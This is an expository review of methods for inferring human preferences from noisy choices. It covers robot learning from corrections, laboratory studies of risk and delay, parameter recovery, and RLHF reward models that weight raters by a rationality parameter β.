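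In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks. The baseline did not estimate β and learned from every push as if it concerned a feature the robot had. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β followed a path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed almost identically. The learned weights showed the same pattern, so estimating β improved the inferred reward function as well as the robot's movements. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, although they rated the methods about equally on completing the task and understanding what they wanted.

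Attributing a real preference to random error usually counts as absorption and is usually a mistake. Here it is useful because none of the robot's features correctly represents the preference. The robot can either treat the push as noise and learn nothing, or attribute it to the wrong feature and learn something false. Treating the push as noise also keeps β low, which gives the robot a signal it can act on.

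*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that a robot with a low β could stop and ask, ignore the input, or learn from it cautiously. It also reports a test with 12 demonstrations of household tasks. Combining the demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with a high β when its list of features included the relevant one, but β stayed low for every goal when that feature was missing, however many demonstrations the robot saw.

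A low β is an imperfect warning of a missing feature, because a clumsy person can also produce one. Bobu also points out that a more expressive model may always find some goal that explains the input, so β can stay high even when the list of features is wrong. Bias terms could have the same effect. If a designer added a term for people who tend to push sideways, it could explain the push away from the body, and the robot would lose its evidence that a feature was missing. More varied input makes it less likely that one wrong explanation will fit all of it.

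### A separate β for each feature

A person can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets the arm pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

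Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality value:

P(path) is proportional to exp(the sum over features of β for the feature × its weight × its amount on the path)

This worsens the usual confound between β and the reward scale, which now affects the ratios between the weights. Demonstrations determine only the product of each feature's β and its weight. Suppose the product is 4 for keeping the cup upright and 0.4 for avoiding the laptop. The person may care a tenth as much about the laptop, or may care equally about both but have attended a tenth as much to the laptop. Both explanations predict the same demonstrations but imply different trade-offs.

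Merker and colleagues have their robot ask for new demonstrations instead of trying to estimate all these values from the original ones. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation for simulated people who do or don't attend to it. A language model, GPT-5.2, can first remove features that a typical person wouldn't care about. When the robot asks for new demonstrations, it names the feature it is uncertain about. It then infers the rewards by assuming that people attended closely to the named feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the original ones. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low β values by tuning them on simulated people.

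In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people knew to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot asked for more demonstrations in one of three ways: with no guidance, by showing the path it currently preferred, or by naming the neglected feature. The researchers scored each learned reward function by the true reward of the paths it selected, scaled to the range of rewards across the test paths.

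Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021, while the other two requests lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. But this comparison changed two things at once, because the robot used a separate β for each feature only when it had named the feature. When the researchers analysed the demonstrations that followed a named feature with the same β for every feature, those demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017 instead of raising it. When they used separate values for all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant.

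Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the richer human model. People who had heard the neglected feature named paid less attention to the others, and a robot with a single β could mistake this inattention for indifference. However, the conditions suited the richer model, because participants knew that all four features mattered and the robot always named the neglected one correctly. If a person didn't care about the laptop, the same model could lead the robot to infer that they did.

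### False beliefs about the controls

Other studies model a specific error. A person who seems to steer a machine badly may be steering well given how they believe it works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) find the beliefs about the machine's movement that best explain a person's actions on tasks with known rewards, then use those beliefs to infer rewards on new tasks.

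One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes each button does. If they only ever head for one target, the belief that every button leads straight to it explains anything they do. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's beliefs are close to reality, which made the estimates more accurate when the assumption was true.

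Reward inference was tested only with simulated people, on a grid where the person's beliefs about movement were badly wrong. The simple baseline assumed that the person knew how movement worked, and it used a fixed noise level. It failed to recover the rewards, while the same inference method succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. Fixing the noise level matters less if the size of the rewards is free to vary.

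The most relevant comparison is with a third method, which estimated the beliefs and rewards together without any known tasks. It did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to the impossibility theorem on inferring a planner and a reward function together. Both richer methods allowed for false beliefs, so the gap in performance came from whether the robot had separate evidence about those beliefs.

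The human study used Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. Twelve people played without help while the algorithm learned how they believed the game worked. Their beliefs resembled a slower version of the game. The system then inferred where each player expected a button press to take the lander, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

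This is evidence that the assistance was useful, but not that the system can infer rewards accurately, because it never had to infer what the players valued. The study also compared assistance with no assistance, not with assistance based on a simpler human model. The assisted lander moved 30% more slowly on average, so a system that only slowed the game might have produced some of the same improvement.

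### Partners whose rewards the robot knows

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave a robot the rewards and probabilities a person faced and had it predict the person's choice. Their simple model of the person was Boltzmann-rational. The richer model, which had five more parameters, used cumulative prospect theory, an economic model in which people distort probabilities and respond differently to gains and losses. The researchers fitted both models, including β, to the same data.

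In a survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. A Boltzmann-rational model can't predict this, because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above 50% unless β is negative. The richer model predicted these choices much better. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping was the better option and the two models did about equally well.

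The robot arm had a similar problem when it helped people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower, and ten people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. The robot with the Boltzmann-rational model kept predicting that they would build the unstable tower, so it reached for cups that its partner wanted. With the richer model, the pairs finished significantly faster and the arm moved a shorter distance.

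The laboratory result is stronger evidence for the richer model than its better fit to the survey. For the cup survey, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to people's choices and scored it on those same choices. The share of people who preferred the stable tower is a single number, and a model with six parameters is flexible enough to match it. The significance tests also compared 30 sampled sets of parameters, not individual participants. The researchers warn that the richer model could overfit when data are scarce.

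A still simpler robot could have counted how often people built each tower, then reached for the cups they usually left. It might have done just as well in the laboratory, where the choice never changed. A theory of risk should do better than counting when the rewards or probabilities change, but the cup study didn't test such changes.

It's also unclear whether these choices are mistakes. Someone who takes a certain 20 points over a gamble worth 21 on average gives up an average of one point, but may value certainty more. A driver may dislike running a red light for reasons unrelated to the ticket. The richer model attributes these choices to distorted perception because the experimenters have already fixed what the person wants. Without that information, the robot couldn't tell from the same choices whether they came from a distortion or a preference.

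*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presents a model of human behaviour that allows for systematic errors without specifying which ones. The model assigns probabilities to policies, which are whole ways of behaving across situations, instead of treating each error as independent. It updates on a person's actions within a single episode, so if a cook keeps carrying plates the long way round the kitchen, the robot can learn to predict the detour. It matched models trained to imitate people at predicting behaviour and supporting cooperation, with far less data.

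Imitation is the less structured alternative here, so this comparison shows the benefit of assumptions when data are scarce. It doesn't show how much the model improves on a Boltzmann-rational model with a fitted β. The robot can also learn to expect the cook's detour without learning whether the cook likes the long way or has failed to notice the short one.

### A rational driver and a neural network

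In the studies above, the richer model usually had more freedom than the simple one. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human–robot interaction, compares a neural network with a rational-agent model that has more built-in structure but less freedom. The rational-agent model assumes that a driver chooses the best plan according to a weighted list of features, such as making progress and avoiding other cars. The robot learns only the weights and has no noise level to fit when it predicts the driver's plan. The network learns to predict the driver's movements without assuming that the driver has goals.

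In the simulation, two trucks block the centre and right lanes ahead of a robot car. The robot's best move is to merge into the left lane in front of a human driver, who will slow down to let it in. Both models began with recordings of the driver alone on the road. With only these recordings, the robot using the rational-agent model merged in front, because that model included the assumption that drivers avoid collisions and so predicted that this one would make room. The robot using the network waited for the driver to pass, because the recordings didn't show the driver reacting to another car.

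More data from recordings of another car driving nearby didn't improve the network, and neither did more data from the robot's own attempts. The robot never tried to merge in front of the driver, so its data contained no examples of the driver making room. The network matched the rational-agent model only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a robot that could already perform the best manoeuvre, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

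This test favoured the rational-agent model, because the simulated driver behaved exactly as the model assumed. The researchers then changed the driver. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. In most cases, the rational-agent model still did better at first. With enough data, the network often caught up but didn't overtake it.

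Sometimes the rational-agent model helped because its prediction was wrong. It expected the aggressive driver to slow down, so the robot merged in front. With an accurate prediction, the robot would have judged the merge not worthwhile, because it planned only a short distance ahead. But merging earned more reward over the whole drive. The wrong prediction compensated for the robot's short planning horizon, much as two opposite biases can cancel in an estimate of someone's values.

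The rational-agent model also transferred better than the network when the researchers trained both on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. Some of those drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the rational-agent model still predicted that they would let the robot in. The network predicted poorly because the situations no longer resembled its training data.

All the drivers were simulated, and the study scored the robot on its reward, not on how accurately it inferred the driver's weights. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would usually perform better given enough data of the right kind. They had abandoned an earlier task, in which the robot approached from behind to make the driver change lanes, because most wrong predictions had the driver moving out of the way, so the robot still chose the correct plan.

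## Laboratory choices about risk and delay

Economists and psychologists have estimated preferences and errors together for decades, mostly from choices between gambles. Their simple model is expected utility plus noise. Utility is a reward function for money, and a gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In this model, people usually choose the gamble with the higher expected utility, but noise sometimes leads them to choose the other. Richer models add a systematic distortion, such as treating small chances as larger than they are. A laboratory session can collect a hundred choices from each participant, so researchers can compare the models separately for each person.

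### Expected utility plus noise

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 pairs, then repeated the questions on another day. The prizes were £0, £10, £20 and £30. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, recount that Hey and Orme assumed everyone was different and fitted 11 models to each person separately. For many participants, Hey and Orme could not show that several of the richer models were better than expected utility.

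They concluded that expected utility plus noise is a reasonable approximation (quoted in Stahl, 2017, *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*). They suggested that researchers "now spend some time on thinking about the noise" instead of devising more alternatives.

Stahl reanalysed the first 100 choices with a richer model called rank-dependent utility. It ranks a gamble's prizes from worst to best and distorts F, the probability of getting a given prize or a worse one. One version replaces F with

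Fˢ ÷ (Fˢ + (1 − F)ˢ)

where s is the size of the distortion. If s = 1, the formula leaves F unchanged and the model is expected utility. If s = 0.7, a 10% chance of £30 counts as if it were 18%.

The richest version fitted significantly better than expected utility for 38 of the 80 people. For the other 42, just over half, the simple model was not significantly worse. Stahl then fitted each model to a person's first 50 choices and used it to forecast the next 50. The percentages below, calculated from the log-likelihoods that Stahl reports, are the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

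| Model | Numbers fitted per person | First 50 choices | Next 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Rank-dependent, formula above | 4 | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Rank-dependent, a second one-parameter curve | 4 | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Rank-dependent, a two-parameter curve | 5 | 70.5% | 62.2% |

Expected utility had the worst fit and the best forecasts, while the model with the most parameters had the best fit and the worst forecasts. The forecasts ranked in the same order under a second score that penalises confident mistakes less. Using AIC to choose the model would not have prevented the error. Summed over all 80 people, AIC on the first 50 choices ranks every rank-dependent version above expected utility, with the second one-parameter curve first. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more, ranks expected utility first.

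Overfitting is one explanation, but people may also have changed during the session, perhaps by trying out different approaches in the first dozen choices. Even the expected-utility estimates from the first half failed a statistical test on the second half for 52.5% of participants. Stahl therefore simulated people who never changed. The richer, rank-dependent model still forecast poorly after samples of the usual size, and became worth using only after about 200 choices. Choosing between the models according to the amount of data improved the forecasts, but still required at least 100 choices.

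The payments may also have made overfitting worse. The two gambles in a pair differed by about £1.50 in average winnings, but the experimenters paid out on only one randomly selected choice, so thinking carefully about any one question was worth about 1.5p.

Larger samples reduce overfitting, but they also make significance tests less useful for choosing a model. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, point out that expected utility, like any theory, is not exactly true, so with enough data a test will always reject it in favour of a more general theory, even if the improvement is too small to matter.

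In one experiment, participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a glass-sided bingo blower. They could see the balls flying around but could not count them, so they could not work out the probabilities. The researchers compared theories by how well each explained and predicted the bets, allowing for the theory's complexity. Simple rules of thumb performed better than the elegant theories. One such rule was to choose the bet whose worst outcome is best. Someone who follows that rule reveals very little about their utilities, because the rule depends only on which amounts are larger.

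### Parameter recovery

Before researchers interpret an estimate as a fact about a person, they can test whether their experiment and fitting method could find the right answer. They generate choices from known parameters, as in the studies of simulated people, then fit the model to those choices and compare the estimates with the known values. Economists and psychologists call this parameter recovery. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that fails even when choices follow the model exactly is unlikely to work on real people.

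Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, used parameter recovery to study cumulative prospect theory, the richer model in Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking study. In its usual form, the values of gaining and losing an amount x are

value of gaining x = xᵃ

value of losing x = −λ × xᵇ

The exponents a and b set how quickly extra money loses its effect, and λ is the loss-aversion parameter. Nilsson and colleagues found that the model can produce loss aversion without λ unless researchers constrain the parameters.

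An invented example shows how. Suppose one person has λ = 2 and both exponents equal to 0.8, so that a loss always counts twice as much as an equal gain. Another person has λ = 1, which seems to mean no loss aversion, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.95. A loss then counts x to the power of 0.15 times as much as an equal gain:

| Amount at stake | Weight of a loss if λ = 2 | Weight of a loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
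| $10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| $50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| $100 | 2 | 2.0 |
| $200 | 2 | 2.2 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 4.0 |

In an experiment with stakes between $50 and $200, these two people would make almost the same choices among gambles that mix gains and losses. Different combinations of estimates for λ and the exponents could therefore fit the data about equally well. The difference would matter to an adviser who used the estimates to plan someone's savings, because at $10,000 one model gives losses twice as much weight as the other.

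When the exponents differ, λ also depends on the unit of money. If the researcher records the second person's choices in cents instead of dollars, the same behaviour gives λ = 0.5. That would normally mean the person minds losses less than they enjoy gains, although a $100 loss counts twice as much as a $100 gain. Setting a equal to b removes this problem, but any real difference between the exponents then affects the estimate of λ. A better solution is to include gambles that involve only losses, which let the researcher estimate b separately because λ multiplies both options equally.

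*Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, a 2020 conference abstract, makes the general point that some values of a parameter are easier to recover than others, and that how well one parameter can be recovered depends on the other parameters. It proposes checking, for each experimental design, how much a model's predictions change as each parameter changes.

Nilsson and colleagues recommend hierarchical estimation, which fits everyone at once and pulls each person's estimates towards the group's. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found that a method of this kind made estimates for individuals significantly more reliable. But when *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared hierarchical and separate estimates for people who made risky choices on two occasions, which did better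 depended on how the researchers measured stability and predictive accuracy. Reliability is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since a method that gave everyone the group average would produce very stable estimates but erase every difference between people.

### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Even a model with a single preference parameter can fail if its noise is in the wrong place. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function for money:

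utility of m dollars = m to the power of (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The number r measures risk aversion. At r = 0, the person cares only about average winnings, which are $6.90 for the gamble. When r is above about 0.19, the person prefers the certain $5. More risk-averse people should therefore take the gamble less often.

The usual way to add noise is to put the two expected utilities into the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, this gives the middle column below. The last column comes from a different model, in which the noise affects r itself, so that a person is more cautious on some occasions than on others:

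| Risk aversion r | Takes the gamble, noise added to utility | Takes the gamble, noise added to r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

In the middle column, the probability of gambling falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises again. An observer who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time cannot tell whether that person is mildly risk-averse (r = 0.32) or extremely so (r = 2). If someone takes it only 5% of the time, the model's best fit is r = 0.75, however cautious the person is.

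This happens because of the scale of the utilities. At r = 0, the gamble has a utility of 6.9 and the certain $5 has a utility of 5. At r = 5, their utilities are −0.225 and −0.0004. The cautious person strongly prefers the $5, but the formula puts the two utilities much closer together while the noise stays the same size, so the choice looks almost random.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. It happens with both utility functions economists use most, and with any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each option. Multiplying all the prizes by a large number makes it worse, because the turning point moves down towards the level of risk aversion at which the person is indifferent between the gambles.

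They then reanalysed choices by 253 people in an earlier experiment. The standard model estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66, which is above the turning point for 22 of the experiment's 36 choices. The model with noise in r estimated 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, so the comparison does not prove the higher estimates are right, but the gap has the direction and pattern the theorem predicts.

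The same problem can arise in choices about delay. Apesteguia and Ballester compare an extra $6,000 in ten years with an extra $5,000 in five. Only a patient person should wait for the larger amount. With value measured in thousands of dollars and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people who don't discount will wait 73% of the time. The prediction falls to 26% for people who discount at 19% a year, but rises back to 46% for those who discount at 100%, because neither amount is then worth much today.

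This matters less in practice than the problem with risk. It becomes serious only when both payments are far away, which is unusual in experiments. It can disappear when one payment is immediate, because discounting does not shrink that payment. In the same experiment, the two models gave nearly identical estimates of impatience (0.27 and 0.26). Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) have since developed a model in which people's preferences about risk and time jointly vary at random.

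### Choosing where to put the noise

In the gamble example, both models have one parameter for the preference and one for the noise, so the improvement did not require an extra parameter. Hey and Orme had added random error to the difference in value between two gambles, and another study published the same year had addressed the same question with a different account of error. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) set out to compare the two accounts, because the choice between them could affect how a theory of preferences was judged.

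Noise in r has its own weakness, because the model then predicts that nobody will ever choose an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion. A single accidental choice of that option would have a probability of zero, and no value of r could explain the person's record. A designer who used this model would need to add some chance of an outright mistake.

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed another remedy, contextual utility, which rescales the utilities in each choice so that the worst possible prize counts as 0 and the best as 1. In the example above, the gamble is then worth 0.1 at every level of risk aversion, while the value of the certain $5 rises from 0.07 at r = 0 to 0.81 at r = 2 and almost 1 at r = 5. The predicted chance of gambling therefore falls steadily as risk aversion rises, as it should. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this remedy can fail when the gambles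 have more than three possible prizes between them.

Wilcox found that contextual utility gave the best fit and the best forecasts on Hey and Orme's data. Stahl found that it fitted slightly worse than ordinary expected utility, and suggested that the difference might come from using only the first 100 choices and fitting each person separately.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making*, combined three models of noise with three models of preferences: expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two. Their conclusions about people's attitudes to risk changed drastically across combinations. Expected utility was the least sensitive to the choice of noise model, which is a practical argument for using this simple model when the form of the noise is unknown.

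But the mixture with contextual utility gave the best fit and the best predictions of new data, so added structure does not always reduce accuracy. Harrison and Rutström had used a similar mixture, in which the data determine how much weight each theory gets. They wanted to allow for differences between people in experiments too short to fit a separate model to each person.

### Noise that looks like caution

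People also differ in how noisy their choices are, and an analysis that ignores this can mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preferences. Several studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?*, Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström (2016) found that random choices could produce this link.

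Suppose an experiment offers ten choices between a safe and a risky option, and measures risk aversion by the number of safe choices. Two people have the same preferences and would each choose the safe option three times if they made no mistakes. One is careful and does so. The other answers four questions in ten by flipping a coin, and so makes 3.8 safe choices on average (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5) and appears more risk-averse.

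Suppose the experimenter changes the prizes so that both people prefer the safe option in seven questions. The careless person then makes 6.2 safe choices on average and looks less cautious. Random answers always pull the average count towards five, so the direction of the error depends on the questions and not on the person.

Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds of list to participants from the general Danish population. Lower cognitive ability was associated with more risk aversion on one kind and less on the other. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to random decision-making and not to risk preferences.

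A designer who had seen only the first list might have added a bias term for excessive caution among people who score badly on tests. The term would have improved the fit but made the inferred values worse on the second list. Giving each person their own β addresses the actual cause. Fitting one β for everybody would not be enough, because the careless person's extra errors would still distort the estimate of their risk aversion, the only other adjustable number.

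### Where expected utility fails

The argument for adding structure is that people's choices show patterns that random error cannot produce. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, Starmer (2000) reviewed the experiments and concluded that adding one parameter to expected utility significantly improved predictions for a large body of simple choices. The parameter represents a tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. In one study that Starmer describes, expected utility was the best model for only about 20% of participants. Starmer also reports that violations of expected utility mostly involve outcomes that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, so which model fits best in a study could depend on how many such outcomes it includes.

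Insurance is an example outside the laboratory. Suppose someone would pay $100 for a policy, and the insurer offers a version that has a 1% chance of not paying a valid claim. Expected utility implies that this person should pay about $99 for that version. In surveys, people demand a far larger discount, which makes sense if they give a 1% chance more than 1% of the weight in their decision.

Expected utility can also make badly wrong predictions when it is extended from small stakes to large ones, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in a theorem that Starmer discusses. Suppose a person would only just turn down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110. If an observer explains this with a utility function under which attitudes to gambles do not depend on wealth, that function also implies that the person would refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any amount, even a billion dollars. Loss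 aversion is a more believable explanation, because a person who counts losses double would refuse the first bet but accept the second if the prize were more than $2,000.

Here the structured model makes better inferences because it gives sensible answers outside the range of the data. As with the cup-stacking choices, though, it does not show whether the double weight on losses is a mistake or a preference.

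One experiment identifies an error more directly. Tversky and Kahneman offered people two lotteries in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. For every colour, the second lottery paid at least as much as the first, and for some it paid more. All 88 participants chose the second. The experimenters then merged the colours that had the same prize within each lottery, which left the chances of winning or losing each amount unchanged:

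| | No change | Win $45 | Win $30 | Lose $10 | Lose $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 90% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Second lottery | 90% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

In this form, 58% of people chose the first lottery. It has two ways to win and one way to lose, whereas the second has one way to win and two ways to lose. Other experiments in Starmer's review show that splitting an outcome into parts changes how attractive an option seems.

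No utility function that favours more money can explain this majority. The second lottery has the higher expected utility under every such function, so a Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β gives the first lottery a probability below 50%. Rank-dependent utility can't explain the majority either, because it favours the second lottery however it distorts the probabilities. The model with noise in r gives the first lottery a probability of zero. Starmer notes that the result is consistent with the original version of prospect theory, in which people first simplify the options, although economists had largely set that version aside.

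The observer can recognise this error because the description changed while the prizes and their probabilities did not. The inference still relies on the normative assumption that people want more money and do not care how many colours of marble produce it, but hardly anyone would reject that assumption. Few of the biases that designers want to correct can be tested this clearly.

Much larger datasets have since added to the evidence that richer models predict choices better. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected choices on nearly 10,000 problems and found models that predicted them better than the classical theories. This is consistent with Stahl's result, since a flexible model that overfits 50 choices may do well with many thousands.

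A model can have high predictive accuracy and still have low inferential accuracy. It could learn from thousands of people that most choose the first marble lottery, and predict the next group's choices very well, without representing that choice as a mistake. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) raises a related concern about prediction tournaments, in which teams fit models to one set of problems and compete to predict choices on another. These tournaments reward numerical precision and leave out other ways of judging whether a model is plausible.

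### How long people take to choose

All of these models rely on an assumption about the shape of the noise. Suppose a person orders soup 73% of the time and a sandwich otherwise. A Boltzmann-rational model concludes that soup is worth more, because it assumes random influences favour the two equally. But soup might seem better by 0.5 on the days they order it and worse by 3 on the rest. The person would then value soup 0.445 less than the sandwich on average, despite ordering it far more often.

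People tend to choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove in *Time Will Tell* that this relationship can let researchers infer a preference from response times without assuming any particular shape for the noise.

The proof relies on counting how many times the person chose each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit. A choice made within a given limit means that the difference in value that day was at least a certain size. If soup leads at every limit, then for every size, differences at least that large favour soup at least as often as they favour the sandwich, so soup's average value must be at least as high as the sandwich's.

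In the example, the person orders the sandwich quickly and the soup slowly. They therefore choose the sandwich more often at short time limits, even though they choose soup more often overall, so the observer cannot conclude that they prefer soup. The Boltzmann-rational model, which uses only the totals, would have got the preference backwards.

This method adds response times as evidence instead of adding a bias term. It replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that larger differences in value produce faster choices, which researchers can test. It still treats whatever drives the choice on average as the preference. If the smell of doughnuts adds 3 to their pull at the counter, a tempted person will choose one as quickly as someone who loves doughnuts, so response times cannot show how much of the attraction is temptation.

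## Human ratings used to train language models

Companies that train language models collect choices much like the ones in laboratory experiments. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output one score for each answer. They then adjust the original language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for writing too differently from before. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

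### A choice between two answers

The reward model turns scores into predicted picks with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(rater picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded picks as probable as possible. The Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with β = 1, gives the probability of each pick. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A one point above B.

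Assuming β = 0.5 for every comparison would double the gaps between scores without changing their order. Sun and Shen point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model only has to get the order right. Larger gaps make the penalty for drifting weaker relative to the scores, but a developer can cancel this by doubling the penalty.

Letting β vary between raters can change how answers are ranked. Suppose an expert picks a short answer over a long one 73% of the time, and a layperson picks the long one 73% of the time, over equally many comparisons. With a single β, the two answers get the same score. If the developer keeps β = 1 for the expert but decides that the layperson is careless and assigns β = 0.2, the short answer scores 0.74 higher. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the short answer ranks higher only because of the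 developer's opinion of the raters.

Varying β by question has a similar effect, because a reward model learns general features, such as how much length is worth, from all the questions together. Questions with a higher β influence those features more.

### Discounting ratings that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a method that gives each rating its own β:

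β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the rating reflects a cognitive bias. In the larger of two experiments, the threshold θ was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30, so β was 0.95 for a rating with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5. In practice, this nearly deletes ratings with a high D.

No human raters took part. The researchers took multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, 205 from a dataset called BRU and about 29,000 from one called CogBias, and paired the correct answer to each with a biased one. They then marked the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. After training a language model on these artificial ratings, they counted how often it answered correctly:

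| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the ratings | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Fixed or random β | about 1.7% | 9 to 10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model was significant on CogBias but not on BRU, which had only 21 test questions. The very low baselines are unsurprising, because three quarters of the ratings favoured the biased answer and a reward model that learned them accurately would favour it too. Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all failed in the same way, as expected if β changes only the scale. With equal numbers of biased and correct ratings, the gap was smaller, at 82.7% against 47.9%.

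The method works because β depends on which answer the rater chose. If three out of four ratings favour the biased answer and all four have the same β, the biased answer scores higher whatever that β is. The correct answer scores higher only if the β for biased choices is less than a third of the β for correct ones. An ablation on BRU, which removed parts of the method, supports this. The model was right 54.6% of the time when β depended on the chosen answer, but 9.4% of the time, no better than the baseline, when β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias.

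This also means the formula no longer describes how anyone chooses. If the correct answer scores one point higher, β = 0.95 gives it a 72% chance of being picked, while β = 0.05 gives the biased answer a 49% chance, for a total of 121%. The method is better understood as weighting ratings by whether the judge approves of them.

The judge therefore supplies most of the knowledge. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the baseline for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way, and tuned k and θ on questions with known answers. They compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with dropping the suspicious ratings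 or training on the judge's own preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting β adds anything to having a good judge.

True but unusual preferences would lose influence too. Suppose a rater prefers advice to finish a course they have already paid for, because they hate leaving things unfinished. A judge that mistakes this choice for the sunk cost fallacy would set β close to zero. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because every question had a correct answer and no rater had tastes of their own.

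The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a good defence for puzzles about probability, but a weaker one for advice about how to live. The study improved the trained model's answers to questions with right answers, and it had no real preferences to recover.

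### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", its term for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer would win against the others.

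Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% of the time on average. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B.

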